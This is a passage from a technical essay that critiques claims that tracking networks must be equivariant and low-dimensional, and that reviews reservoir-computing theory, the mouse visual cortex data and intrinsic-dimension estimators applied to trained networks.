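where Dp is the matrix of derivatives of p. In the simplest case the state is one number that should match the brightness of one pixel, F is zero, and K is −5 per second. The error then shrinks by a factor of about 150 every second while the brightness stays constant. If the brightness rises steadily by 10 units a second, the state ends up following 2 units behind.

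Ruffini gives a general form of this trade-off. For suitable positive constants α and β,

dV/dt ≤ −α‖E‖² + β‖dIθ/dt‖²,

so in the long run the squared error is at most β/α times the largest squared speed of the input. His conditions on the gain are too weak to guarantee it, though. He asks that Dp·K be negative semi-definite, meaning that EᵀDp·K·E is never positive, and that K commute with the generators. A gain of zero meets both conditions and corrects nothing. In the one-pixel case, F = 2E with K = −1 meets them as well, and the error grows. The gain has to be strong enough to overcome whatever F does to the error.

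### What equivariance would require of the weights

According to step 2, a network that tracks every image in the family must satisfy

F(γ·x; w, γ·I) = γ·F(x; w, I) and p(γ·x) = γ·p(x)

for every transformation γ. If we start the network in a transformed state and show it the transformed image, it should go through a transformed copy of its original trajectory. On the right-hand side, γ acts on a velocity. A rotation turns the velocity, while a shift leaves it unchanged, since two points that move in parallel have the same velocity.

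Requiring equivariance restricts a network's weights heavily. For example, a network with two state variables might follow a dot in the plane according to dx/dt = −W(x − θ), where θ is the dot's position and W is a two-by-two matrix of weights. Rotational equivariance requires W to commute with every rotation, which holds only if its rows have the form (a, −b) and (b, a), leaving two free parameters instead of four. The reduction is greater in larger networks. If 100 units form a ring and the transformations shift the activity around it, every unit must have the same pattern of incoming weights relative to its own position, which cuts the number of independent weights from 10,000 to 100. Convolutional networks, the standard design for processing images, share weights across positions in the same way. Ruffini compares the constraints he expects to those in networks that engineers design to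 be equivariant, where some weights are tied together and whole blocks of others are zero.

For continuous transformations it is enough to check the generators. Putting γ = 1 + εT into the condition and keeping terms of first order in ε gives

(∂F/∂x)·Tx + (∂F/∂I)·TI = T·F,

one equation for each generator T, which has to hold at every state and for every image in the family. (Ruffini's version omits the second term, which is correct only if the transformation leaves the input unchanged.)

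### Does tracking imply equivariance?

Ruffini and colleagues assume the condition rather than derive it. They write "We assume the system is symmetric", then immediately describe the condition as "simply a consequence of the input tracking constraints" and of the Lie generative model. In the later paper, Ruffini writes that effective tracking "demands" it.

Part of the claim does follow. Suppose the network settles whenever the image is still, and its readout then equals the image. Replacing the image I with γ·I changes the settled readout from I to γ·I, so the settled readout is equivariant. This only restates that tracking works. The condition on F is much stronger, because it covers every state the network can be in, including those it passes through before it settles.

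A network with a single state variable shows that the stronger condition can fail. Let the input be a number θ, let the readout be x itself, and let

dx/dt = −(1 + x²)(x − θ).

The first factor on the right is always at least 1, so x converges to θ from either side. The error shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, for every θ and every starting point. Adding a constant to θ is a symmetry of the family of inputs. Equivariance would require the velocity to stay the same when we add that constant to both x and θ. But the velocity is −2 at x = 1 and θ = 0, and −5 at x = 2 and θ = 1. The network therefore tracks every input even though its dynamics do not have the symmetry of the inputs.

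Ruffini and colleagues allow transformations to act on the state in complicated, nonlinear ways, but no smooth action can make these dynamics equivariant. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches small distances around a point without changing the rate at which they decay, so equivariance under a smooth action would require small errors near θ to decay at the same rate for every θ. They decay at the rate 1 + θ², which is 1 when θ = 0 and 5 when θ = 2.

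The difference affects the shape of the path as well as the speed. With weights of 1 for horizontal errors and 3 for vertical errors, and no cross-connections, the dot-following network follows the dot anywhere in the plane. If its state starts diagonally above and to the right of a stationary dot, the vertical error shrinks faster than the horizontal one, so the state approaches along a curve. If we rotate the dot and the starting state together by 45 degrees but keep the same weights, the state starts directly above the dot and approaches in a straight line.

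The parts of the state that p does not select are even less constrained. Let u follow the input θ through du/dt = −(u − θ), and add a hidden variable z with dz/dt = θz − z³. The readout u tracks θ. When θ is −1, z always returns to zero. When θ is 1, zero is unstable and z settles at either 1 or −1. A reversible transformation from the dynamics at θ = −1 to those at θ = 1 would have to turn one resting point into three, which is impossible. So even the settled states of this network lack the symmetry, except in their readout. In Ruffini and colleagues' example of a person watching a hand, the readout takes up about one in 16,000 of the brain's coordinates, which leaves plenty of room for such variables.

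Feedforward networks have similar freedom. Ruffini and colleagues consider an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output. A small transformation T₀ of the input passes through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by its weights Wₗ and the slopes Jₗ of its activation functions. The change in the output has to match the change in the input, so

J_{L−1}W_{L−1} · … · J₁W₁ · T₀ = T₀

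on the images in question. This is a correct consequence of reproducing them all. But it constrains only the product of the layers. In a linear network with two layers, the first can apply any invertible matrix, as long as the second applies its inverse.

All of this assumes that the network tracks every image the transformations can produce, but in practice training covers only some of them. A network trained on images of an elbow bending from 0 to 90 degrees has to reproduce those images, but tracking them does not constrain how it responds to an elbow at 120 degrees. Whether it extends the pattern depends on its architecture and how it learned.

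### What might restore the stronger claim

The most natural assumption to add is a preference for simplicity, because Ruffini and colleagues' agents already favour short programs. The equation dx/dt = −(x − θ) is shorter than the counterexample, tracks just as well and is equivariant. A theorem with this assumption would resemble Conant and Ashby's, which also holds only for regulators without needless complexity.

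Simplicity depends on the available parts, however. Many networks consist of units whose output levels off at a maximum and a minimum. Let the output be u = tanh(z), which stays between −1 and 1, and correct the internal variable z in the most direct way:

dz/dt = −(u − θ).

The output approaches every θ between −1 and 1, but small errors decay at the rate 1 − θ², which is 1 at θ = 0 and 0.19 at θ = 0.9. To make the rate uniform, the designer would have to divide the correction by 1 − u². That makes the equation longer, so the simplest tracker built from these parts is less symmetric than the one with a uniform rate.

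Weight sharing guarantees the stronger claim, but only for the transformations the designer has built in. A convolutional network treats a shifted image the same way, except at the edges, because it uses the same weights at each position. This design doesn't require it to treat a rotated image the same way. Ruffini and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can write symmetry conditions into a network or its training objective only if the generators are known. They suggest doing this to reduce "parameter degeneracy", where many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. That problem would not arise in the same form if successful tracking already determined the symmetry of the weights.

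Limited capacity seems less promising as a reason for a network to copy the data's symmetries. A small network cannot store a separate response for every pose of a jointed leg, so it has to reuse some of its computations. This rules out lookup tables but still allows dynamics that vary smoothly with the input. The counterexample has only one state variable and differs from the symmetric tracker by a single coefficient, the 1 in front of x².

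A more direct remedy is to specify both the target and how the readout approaches it. Suppose the readout has to satisfy dp/dt = −k(p − I) from every state, with the same k for every image. This equation is equivariant under shifts and rotations, because the velocity depends only on the error and rotates with it. The requirement is much stricter than tracking, but it still leaves the hidden variables unconstrained. To extend the symmetry to them, the task would have to constrain them too, for example by making them contribute to later readouts.

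A training objective can also favour symmetry without requiring it. In Ruffini and colleagues' equations for learning, the weights stop changing when the error is zero, so a network that reaches zero error with asymmetric weights keeps them. While errors remain, training may reward faster correction, and if all images are equally common and errors on them are penalised equally, the network is under some pressure to treat them alike. How closely real networks approach equivariance is therefore an empirical question.

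### Measuring the symmetry a network has learned

Ruffini and colleagues describe LieGG, a method that Moskalev and colleagues developed for finding the symmetries of a trained network. It uses the fact that invariance is a linear condition on a symmetry's generator, the matrix T that moves an input x by a small amount εTx. This movement changes the network's output f by ε∇f(x)·Tx, where ∇f(x) is the gradient, and T generates a learned symmetry if the change is zero for every input in the data. Each input gives one equation for the entries of T, and LieGG collects the equations in a "polarization matrix". A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that this matrix shrinks to almost nothing, which are the generators that approximately satisfy all the equations.

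To see how this identifies a rotation, let f(x, y) = x² + y², which is constant on circles, and let T have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 2a = 0, 2d = 0 and 2(a + b) + 2(c + d) = 0, respectively. Up to scale, the only solution sends (x, y) to (−y, x), which generates rotations. If the network learned x² + 4y² instead, the same calculation would give (−4y, x), which moves points around ellipses. A network can thus have an exact symmetry that differs from the one in the data, or an approximate version of the correct one.

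LieGG recovered rotation symmetry from a network trained on rotated MNIST digits. Moskalev and colleagues also use two scores, "symmetry variance" and "symmetry bias", to assess how thoroughly a network has learned an invariance. The recovery of rotation shows that a network can learn a continuous symmetry from examples, without having it built in. But training on rotated digits rewards invariance directly, because a digit keeps its label when it turns. The polarization matrix also describes the relation between inputs and outputs, which in a tracking network would be equivariant anyway, so it can't show whether the hidden dynamics are equivariant too.

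Ruffini and colleagues mention two related methods. LieSD finds continuous symmetries from the gradients and outputs of trained networks, and its developers applied it to the motion of two bodies and to identifying top quarks. LaLiGAN looks for new coordinates in which a complicated symmetry becomes linear. LaLiGAN could help where a rotation rearranges pixels, or the activity of hidden units, nonlinearly. It would not help with the counterexample, because the rates of decay there differ in every smooth choice of coordinates.

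Those rates suggest a direct test of the stronger claim. An experimenter could show a recurrent network a still image, wait for the network to settle, disturb its state slightly and measure how quickly each part of the disturbance decays, then repeat this for other poses of the same object. If the dynamics are equivariant and the transformations connect all the poses, every pose must give the same set of decay rates. If only the settled readout is equivariant, the rates can vary between poses, as they do in the tracker with the saturating output. Ruffini lists experiments with equivariant architectures as future work, but this test needs ordinary networks, because an equivariant architecture would have the symmetry whether or not it had learned to track anything.

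## How tracking could confine a network's activity to a reduced manifold

A network can follow its input without sharing the input's symmetries, so step 3 of the tracking argument needs support from something other than step 2. Ruffini and colleagues expect a reduced manifold mainly because a tracking network's readout must stay constant whenever the input does.

### Constant readouts as conserved quantities

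Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities in physical systems that obey a principle of least action. For example, the equations for a planet's orbit are the same whichever way the solar system is turned, so the planet's angular momentum never changes. Ruffini and colleagues use the orbit to show how conserved quantities restrict motion. Six numbers describe the planet's state, three for position and three for velocity. Five conserved quantities fix the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, which leaves one number free, the planet's place along it.

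Neural networks do not generally obey a least-action principle, so Ruffini and colleagues use a looser construction. They take one solution of the network's equations as a reference and label every other solution by the transformation that turns the reference into it. Each solution's label stays the same over time, so the label is a conserved quantity. For example, if x stays constant, the solution x = 5 has the label "shift by 5" relative to x = 0.

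A constant label does not always confine the state, however. The solutions of dx/dt = −x are x = A·e⁻ᵗ. The label A = x·eᵗ never changes, but it depends on time as well as on the state, and x still passes through every value between its starting point and zero. Ruffini and colleagues note that any system of N equations has N − 1 conserved quantities, at least locally. They make the more specific claim that a tracking network's conserved quantities include the Y channels of its readout.

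If the image is still and the network tracks it perfectly, p(x) = I and every channel is constant. Each channel removes one dimension, so the states that match the image form a set of dimension X − Y, which Ruffini calls a leaf. Leaves for different images never meet, because one readout cannot equal two images. When the image changes slowly, the activity moves from leaf to leaf. The image has M parameters, so by Ruffini's count all the leaves together have at most M + X − Y dimensions.

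The comparison with conservation fails when the image changes. The network's velocity depends only on its present state and the present image. If the readout were constant under every still image and from every starting state, its rate of change would be zero for every combination of state and image, so it could not move even when the image changed. A tracker's readout must therefore move toward a new value after such a change, and it can be constant only once it has settled. Ruffini and colleagues allow for this by saying that the constraints may hold as attractors, which are sets of states that nearby states approach.

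### The count for a hand

For the person watching a hand (X about 16 billion, Y a million, M 100), the leaf has 15,999,000,000 dimensions while the hand is still. Slow movement adds at most another 100. The readout removes about 0.006% of the dimensions, so the activity could still vary in almost as many ways as there are neurons.

Ruffini and colleagues expect much stronger confinement. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on recordings from such a brain could reproduce its activity with roughly as many latent variables as the generative model has parameters. For the hand, that would be about 100, which is 160 million times fewer than the count allows.

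Tracking confines the readout. As the hand goes through all its postures, the readout's million channels trace out a set of at most 100 dimensions, because they match images that depend on 100 numbers. If every unit belonged to the readout, Y would equal X and the bound would fall to M. But in the hand example nearly all the units lie outside the readout, and the tracking condition does not restrict them.

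### Two networks that track equally well

Tracking alone does not confine a network's activity to fewer dimensions, as a network of two units shows. The first unit is the readout and follows a single input θ according to dx₁/dt = −(x₁ − θ). The second unit ignores the input and keeps its starting value, so dx₂/dt = 0. Over many runs with different inputs and starting values, the settled states fill the plane. The activity therefore has two dimensions even though the readout tracks the input completely. This equals Ruffini's bound, M + X − Y = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

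Now change the second unit's equation to

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + tanh(2x₁).

If θ is 0.5, the network settles at (0.5, 0.76) wherever it started, and if θ is 1, it settles at (1, 0.96). All the settled states lie on the curve x₂ = tanh(2x₁). The readout behaves as it did before, so the tracking condition cannot explain the difference. The activity is one-dimensional because the second unit's starting value stops having any effect and its activity comes to depend on the first unit.

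An experimenter who watched only one run could miss the second dimension. In the original version, x₂ stays constant throughout a run, so the states lie on a straight line. The second dimension appears only when the experimenter pools runs from different starting points.

When θ changes quickly, the network's state depends on the direction in which θ is moving as well as on its value. For example, if θ = sin t, the first unit settles into x₁ = ½(sin t − cos t), so when the input passes through zero, x₁ is −0.5 on the way up and 0.5 on the way down. The state is still a function of one number, the phase of the cycle, so it traces a closed loop. But if the size of the oscillation also varies from run to run, the loops fill part of the plane, even though θ is a single parameter. The limit of M extra dimensions therefore holds only for slow inputs. A moving hand with 100 posture parameters needs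 at least 200 numbers to describe its mechanical state, because each parameter has a speed as well as a value.

### Networks that forget where they started

A system is contracting if different starting states converge when they receive the same input. For a network that updates in discrete steps, x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k), this means that some constant c below 1 satisfies

‖F(x, u) − F(y, u)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖

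for every pair of states x and y and every input u. With c = 0.5, ten steps reduce any initial difference by a factor of about a thousand.

Much of the theory concerns echo state networks. Their recurrent connections, the "reservoir", are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the readout. A typical update is x_{k+1} = tanh(Ax_k + Wu_k), where A contains the recurrent weights and W the input weights. Such a network has the echo state property, which Jaeger introduced in 2001, if any two starting states converge to each other under the same sequence of inputs. The thesis *Reservoir Computing With Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves that contraction guarantees this property. *Echo State Networks trained by Tikhonov least squares are L2(μ) approximators* (2020) uses a simple sufficient condition, that the norm ‖A‖ is below 1, which means that A shrinks every nonzero vector. Because the slope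 of tanh is at most 1, each step then multiplies the distance between two states by at most ‖A‖.

Researchers can also check for convergence directly. *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025) describes running two copies of one reservoir on the same input, one starting at zero and the other at random values, and checking whether their states merge.

A single linear unit, x_{k+1} = c·x_k + u_k, shows why convergence limits dimension. After many steps its state is

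x_{k+1} = u_k + c·u_{k−1} + c²·u_{k−2} + …,

plus a trace of the starting state that shrinks to nothing. The state has become a fading record of past inputs. Suppose those inputs are measurements of some outside system whose state m changes by a reversible rule. The present m then determines its own past, the past determines all the earlier measurements, and the measurements determine the state of the network. So x = f(m) for some function f, a relation that *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (2025) and related work call generalized synchronization. The same reasoning applies to every unit in a contracting network, however many there are. If f is smooth, the settled activity cannot have more dimensions than the outside system, which is the step that counting readout channels could not supply.

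For f to be smooth, the network must contract strongly enough. Suppose each step back in time can double a small difference between two states of the outside system. A network with c = 0.4 multiplies the influence of each earlier step by 0.4, so the effect of the difference k steps back shrinks as 0.8ᵏ. With c = 0.6, the effect can grow as 1.2ᵏ. The function f is still continuous, but it may be jagged at every scale, and the activity can then have a higher measured dimension than the system driving it. *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (2019) obtains a continuously differentiable f by requiring that ‖A‖ times the largest backward stretching factor be less than 1. In the example that factor is 2, so ‖A‖ would have to be below 0.5.

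Contraction is sufficient to keep a network's activity low-dimensional, but it is not necessary. In the earlier example with the hidden variable dz/dt = θz − z³, the network can settle in either of two states when θ is 1, so it is not contracting, but its attracting states still form curves. A network that must remember an event indefinitely cannot be contracting, because contraction erases the effects of the past.

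Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 simple tasks and found that memory can add dimensions to a network's activity. In one task the network had to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity moved from near zero towards a ring of attracting states, one for each direction, and had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2.35. Two coordinates, the direction and the time within the trial, describe most of this activity. When two stimuli came one after the other and the network had to choose the stronger, it had to remember the first. The estimate then usually rose to between 3.5 and 4.

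### Why a test needs untrained networks

An echo state network inherits the dimension of its input, often exactly, even though its recurrent connections are untrained. An embedding preserves dimension because it is a smooth map that keeps distinct points distinct and does not flatten any direction. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, gives a theorem for an outside system with n dimensions and a random reservoir with more than 2n + 1 units. Under certain conditions, the reservoir's states embed the outside system with a probability greater than zero, even if the reservoir receives only one measured quantity. For n = 100, the theorem requires at least 202 units.

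"Greater than zero" is a weak guarantee, and theorists have tried to strengthen it. Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, showed that randomly generated linear systems embed the dynamics that drive them. *Data-driven cold starting of good reservoirs* (2024) still described the embedding property as the most elusive part of the theory for the usual nonlinear reservoirs. *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* has since proved that generic reservoirs have this property under suitable conditions, and that some sufficiently large ones also preserve lengths and angles.

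Low-dimensional activity in a trained tracker is poor evidence that tracking produced it, since random weights can give the same result. In Fadanni and colleagues' simplest task, the input varies mainly with the direction of the stimulus and the time since it appeared, so the activity of an untrained contracting network with that input should also have about two dimensions.

A convincing test of step 3 would need several controls:

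- The experimenter should compare the trained network with an untrained copy and with a network trained on an unrelated task, using the same inputs and the same method of estimating dimension.
- The inputs should come from a generator with a known number of parameters, including any speeds that vary independently, so that the experimenter can change their dimension and see whether the activity follows.
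- Each network should run from many starting states, with enough time to settle before measurement begins.
- With the input held still, the experimenter should disturb units outside the readout and check whether they return to their previous values.

A further test could separate what the network receives from what it has to track. Suppose a hand with 100 parameters moves slowly in front of a background that varies in 50 independent ways, and the readout has to reproduce only the hand. The activity of an untrained network that embeds its input would have about 150 dimensions. If the trained network's activity had about 100, training would have removed the background variation. The tracking condition alone does not guarantee this reduction, because it allows units outside the readout to keep responding to the background.

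### Changing the dimension of what a mouse sees

An experiment on mice provides one of these controls, a change in the dimension of the input. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded from about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice. In the main recordings, each mouse saw 2,800 natural photographs twice, for half a second at a time. The researchers then measured how much the responses varied along each principal component, ranked from largest to smallest. To exclude noise, they counted only the variation that recurred when the same photograph appeared again. The variance of the n-th component fell roughly as 1/n, even after they removed the pixel correlations found in natural photographs, so the pattern did not simply reflect the images' statistics.

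Their theory relates this rate of decay to smoothness, the requirement that small changes in an image cause only small changes in the response. A striped pattern that can drift in any direction is a simple case, because its direction is a single angle. One can break the response into waves around the circle of directions. A wave with k cycles is k times as steep as a wave of the same height with one cycle, so if its variance is λₖ it contributes k²λₖ to the average squared slope. For a power law, the total is finite only if λₖ falls faster than 1/k³. When the images have d dimensions, the number of waves with up to k cycles grows as kᵈ, so the n-th wave has about n^(1/d) cycles. The variance then has to fall faster than n^(−α), where

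α = 1 + 2/d.

The exponent α is 3 for d = 1, 1.5 for d = 4 and 1.25 for d = 8, and it approaches 1 as d increases. Natural photographs vary in many ways, so a decay of 1/n is about as slow as a smooth response allows. Stringer and colleagues also showed the mice sets of images with fewer dimensions, and the variance fell faster, as the theory predicts.

The same calculation shows how activity can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension. As the striped pattern turns through a full circle, a noise-free response traces a closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. If the variances fall as 1/k⁴, the curve is smooth but extends along as many axes as there are neurons. A long tail of principal components is therefore compatible with claim B.

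These results support the idea that activity inherits its dimension from the input, but they do not show that tracking is the cause. The theory requires only a smooth response, which an untrained network could also have. The mice also had no task that required them to reproduce or follow the images.

### Later estimates from the same cortex

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, argue that Stringer and colleagues' method underestimates how quickly variance falls from one component to the next. Noise can tilt the estimated components away from the directions in which the response to images varies most, and the method cannot recover more components than there are images. Their alternative estimates the averages of the variances, their squares and their higher powers, then fits a spectrum to them. On the original recordings,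 it gave a shallow decline for the leading components and a steeper one for the rest, about 20% steeper than 1/n. Ten components carried about 30% of the variation. In the published version (2025), they conclude that the representation has substantially fewer dimensions than earlier work reported.

The correction matters for the smoothness theory because, by the formula for α, a decay exponent of 1.2 allows a smooth response if the images have more than ten dimensions, while an exponent of exactly 1 would require them to have infinitely many. Neither analysis gives the intrinsic dimension, because both measure how variance is spread over straight axes.

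Fadanni and colleagues used recordings from one of the mice to estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between responses within small neighbourhoods. Two recordings of responses to 2,800 photographs gave estimates of 215 and 189. It took about 1,200 straight axes to capture 95% of the variance, though many of them captured very little of it. They found no sign of curvature and concluded that the responses lie on a nearly flat manifold with roughly 150 dimensions.

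These estimates are well above the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues obtained for ImageNet, the source of the photographs. Responses that depend smoothly on the images alone cannot have more dimensions than the images. Either the ImageNet figures are too low, as Pope and colleagues' noise test suggests they could be, or the neural responses also varied with something other than the image. Differences between the two estimators may also explain part of the gap.

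Fadanni and colleagues still estimated about 12 dimensions for drifting stripes, although the stimuli varied only in direction. The recording used just 32 directions, 11.25 degrees apart. If neighbouring directions activate very different groups of neurons, the responses spread out along many dimensions, as do the thousand pictures of a spot that jumps from pixel to pixel. A one-dimensional curve sampled this sparsely can appear to have many dimensions, so the estimate does not rule one out.

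Larger recordings and other species have given similar variance spectra. In an undated talk, *High-dimensional geometry of visual cortex*, Stringer reported that the activity of 20,000 mouse neurons was also high-dimensional and followed a power law. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found an exponent close to one using only 166 monkey neurons. That analysis used the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise, so it may share the same bias.

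All the mouse data that these researchers reanalysed come from brief, separate presentations. *The fractal brain* (2022) points out that average responses to flashed images leave out the path that activity takes while the input changes. The tracking argument concerns that path, and measuring it would require films in which the experimenter controls both the scene's parameters and how fast they change.

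## Measuring dimension in trained networks and testing for manifolds

Artificial networks are easier to study than a mouse's cortex because a researcher can record every unit without noise, show the network as many inputs as necessary and repeat the measurement on an untrained copy. Estimating the dimension of the activity is still difficult because the usual estimators can have errors as large as the effects researchers report.

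### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Many of these studies use TWO-NN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It is the maximum-likelihood method that Pope and colleagues applied to photographs, but using only each point's two nearest neighbours.

Let r₁ be the distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the next nearest. Suppose the density of the data is constant around the point. For a given r₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within a fraction s of r₂ is sᵈ. It follows that

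P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d) for any μ above 1.

The density itself does not appear in this formula, so the method works equally well where points are crowded and where they are sparse. Taking logarithms, the chance that ln(r₂/r₁) exceeds t is e^(−dt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) over N data points therefore estimates 1/d, which gives

d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

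For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The point at 0 has neighbours at distances 1 and 3, so its ratio is 3. The ratios for the other points are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. The four logarithms add up to 2.60, so the estimate is 4/2.60, or about 1.5, although the true dimension is 1. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces N with N − 1 to remove a slight upward bias, which lowers the estimate to 1.15. With thousands of points, the correction makes no practical difference.

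Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms, and discard the largest 10%. Discarding them matters when some points lie far from the rest. For a 20-dimensional test set with many such outliers, the estimate was 6 with all the ratios and 22 without the largest ones.

### How the estimates go wrong

Noise usually raises the estimated dimension. Suppose a point on a line has neighbours 1 and 2 units away, a ratio of 2. Noise in many directions at right angles to the line adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. If it adds 9, the distances become 3.16 and 3.61, and the ratio falls to 1.14. If every point had a ratio of 2, the estimate would be 1.4, but with a ratio of 1.14 it would be 7.6. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space and added noise to all three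 coordinates. TWO-NN estimated the dimension of the noisy data as 2.99.

Collecting more data can worsen the effect of noise on the dimension estimate, because the nearest neighbours get closer until the distances between them are mostly noise. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates. They recommend varying the sample size and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. Gride, a method from Denti and colleagues, instead compares more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth.

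Curvature affects TWO-NN less, provided the data is dense enough for a point and its two nearest neighbours to lie on a nearly flat patch. For 2,500 points on a swiss roll, the estimated dimension was 2.01.

Pope and colleagues' tests showed that the estimate tends to be too low when the true dimension is high. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is 1.11 in 10 dimensions and 1.01 in 100. In high dimensions, a point's neighbours are almost as far away as the rest of the data, so the density is unlikely to be constant over the region containing them. The number of points needed to keep that region small grows exponentially with d. Denti and colleagues therefore treat estimates for high-dimensional data as lower bounds.

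In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) compared ten estimators on 24 artificial manifolds of known dimension. Even without noise, TWO-NN was wrong by 11% on average and the maximum-likelihood method with more neighbours by 19%. The most accurate method, DANCo, had an average error of 6%. It uses simulation to correct for bias. For each candidate dimension m, it draws as many random points from an m-dimensional ball as there are data points. It then compares these points with the data by the distances to neighbours and the angles between the directions in which a point's neighbours lie. The estimate is the m whose simulated points match the data best. Much of the bias cancels because the simulated points are as sparse as the data.

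DANCo's correction fails when the data doesn't resemble the simulated balls. Huang and colleagues generated points with 70 dimensions and multiplied each by a random factor, much as photographs differ in contrast. DANCo's average estimate fell to 23. When they ignored the average angle between neighbours and kept only the spread of the angles, the estimate was 67. Noise at 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours also raised DANCo's average error to 28%. Using the ratio of the tenth neighbour's distance to the fifth's, instead of a ratio that depends on the nearest neighbour, reduced the error to 18%.

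Their results for real photographs cast doubt on many published figures. For ImageNet pictures of koalas, DANCo gave 25 dimensions, and the version that disregards the average angle gave 45. After they adjusted every picture to the same average brightness and contrast, the two estimates rose to 72 and 70. The adjusted pictures depend smoothly on the originals, so the adjustment could not have added any dimensions. If 70 is about right for the adjusted pictures, the originals have at least 70 dimensions too, and the figures of 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues reported for ImageNet are probably much too low. Huang and colleagues also cite estimates of 66 to 152 dimensions for individual handwritten digits, obtained from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), which are also far above Pope and colleagues' estimates.

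### Dimension from layer to layer

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, measured only the final representations of a face-recognition network and an image classifier, each of which summarises a picture in 512 numbers. They estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16 for the face-recognition network and 19 for the classifier. As a check, they trained another network to compress the 512 numbers to 16 or 19. With 19 numbers, the classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the compression preserved most of its performance.

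Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured the dimension in every layer of image classifiers. It was always far below the number of units in the layer. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted how accurately the network classified new images.

Neither untrained networks nor networks that Ansuini and colleagues trained on randomly assigned labels showed this rise and fall in dimension. Untrained networks can also have low-dimensional activity, so the effect of training is the rise and fall, not the low dimension itself. Principal component analysis did not reveal the pattern.

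However, a classifier does not have to track its input. It can discard everything about a picture except the category, so the dimension could fall towards the output whether or not the tracking argument is correct. Networks that learn to predict or reconstruct their input fit the argument better. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained this way on protein sequences and images. The dimension again rose in the first layers and then fell. The last layers have to help reconstruct the input, so Valeriani and colleagues expected the most meaningful representations in the middle layers.

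Language models have a similar profile. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* gives estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B that rise in the early layers and fall in later ones. The estimates use the activity at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) of each of 10,000 passages of text. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had interpreted this kind of rise as a high-dimensional phase in which a language model forms abstractions.

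Those estimates compare many passages. Researchers can also measure the dimension of the activity at all the tokens within one passage, which reflects how the tokens relate to each other. According to *Intrinsic dimension of prompts in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, this dimension tends to be higher when the model assigns low probability to the tokens that come next.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues measured dimension across the layers of four older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using sets of 500 pictures from seven ImageNet categories. All three of their estimators showed dimension rising and then falling. The peak came 22 to 24% of the way through AlexNet and VGG-16 and 43 to 47% of the way through the ResNets, but its height was very uncertain. For the same activity, the typical estimate at the peak was between 115 and 248 when the calculation left out the average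 angle between neighbours, and between 17 and 37 when it included that angle.

Estimates can still be consistent across networks. Scheidt and Hansen (2023), in *Universality of Intrinsic Dimension of Latent Representations Across Models*, compared three image transformers on small photographs. The estimated dimension differed between image categories but was similar in all three networks, even when they differed in size and training method. The estimates therefore seem to capture a stable property of the images, although it may not be their true dimension.

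### What an apparent rise can mean

Because standard layers cannot add dimensions, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* concludes that the measured profiles do not follow the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias. Treating the data as a union of manifolds does not resolve the conflict, because the estimates still rose when the researchers computed them separately for each ImageNet category in ResNet-34.

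They trace the rise to the distances between representations, which grow with depth in the three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. Suppose every point has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 1.5, so that TWO-NN estimates a dimension of 2.5. Adding 3 to each distance makes them 4 and 4.5, and the estimate rises to 8.5. If a layer multiplied every distance by the same factor, the ratios and the estimate would stay the same, so the expansion must be uneven.

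The number of units cannot explain why the estimated dimension rises in the early layers, because every layer of these models has 4,096 units. The average angle between representations also hardly changes with depth. But the estimates closely follow a measure of how evenly the variance is shared among the principal components, which also rises in the early layers and falls later.

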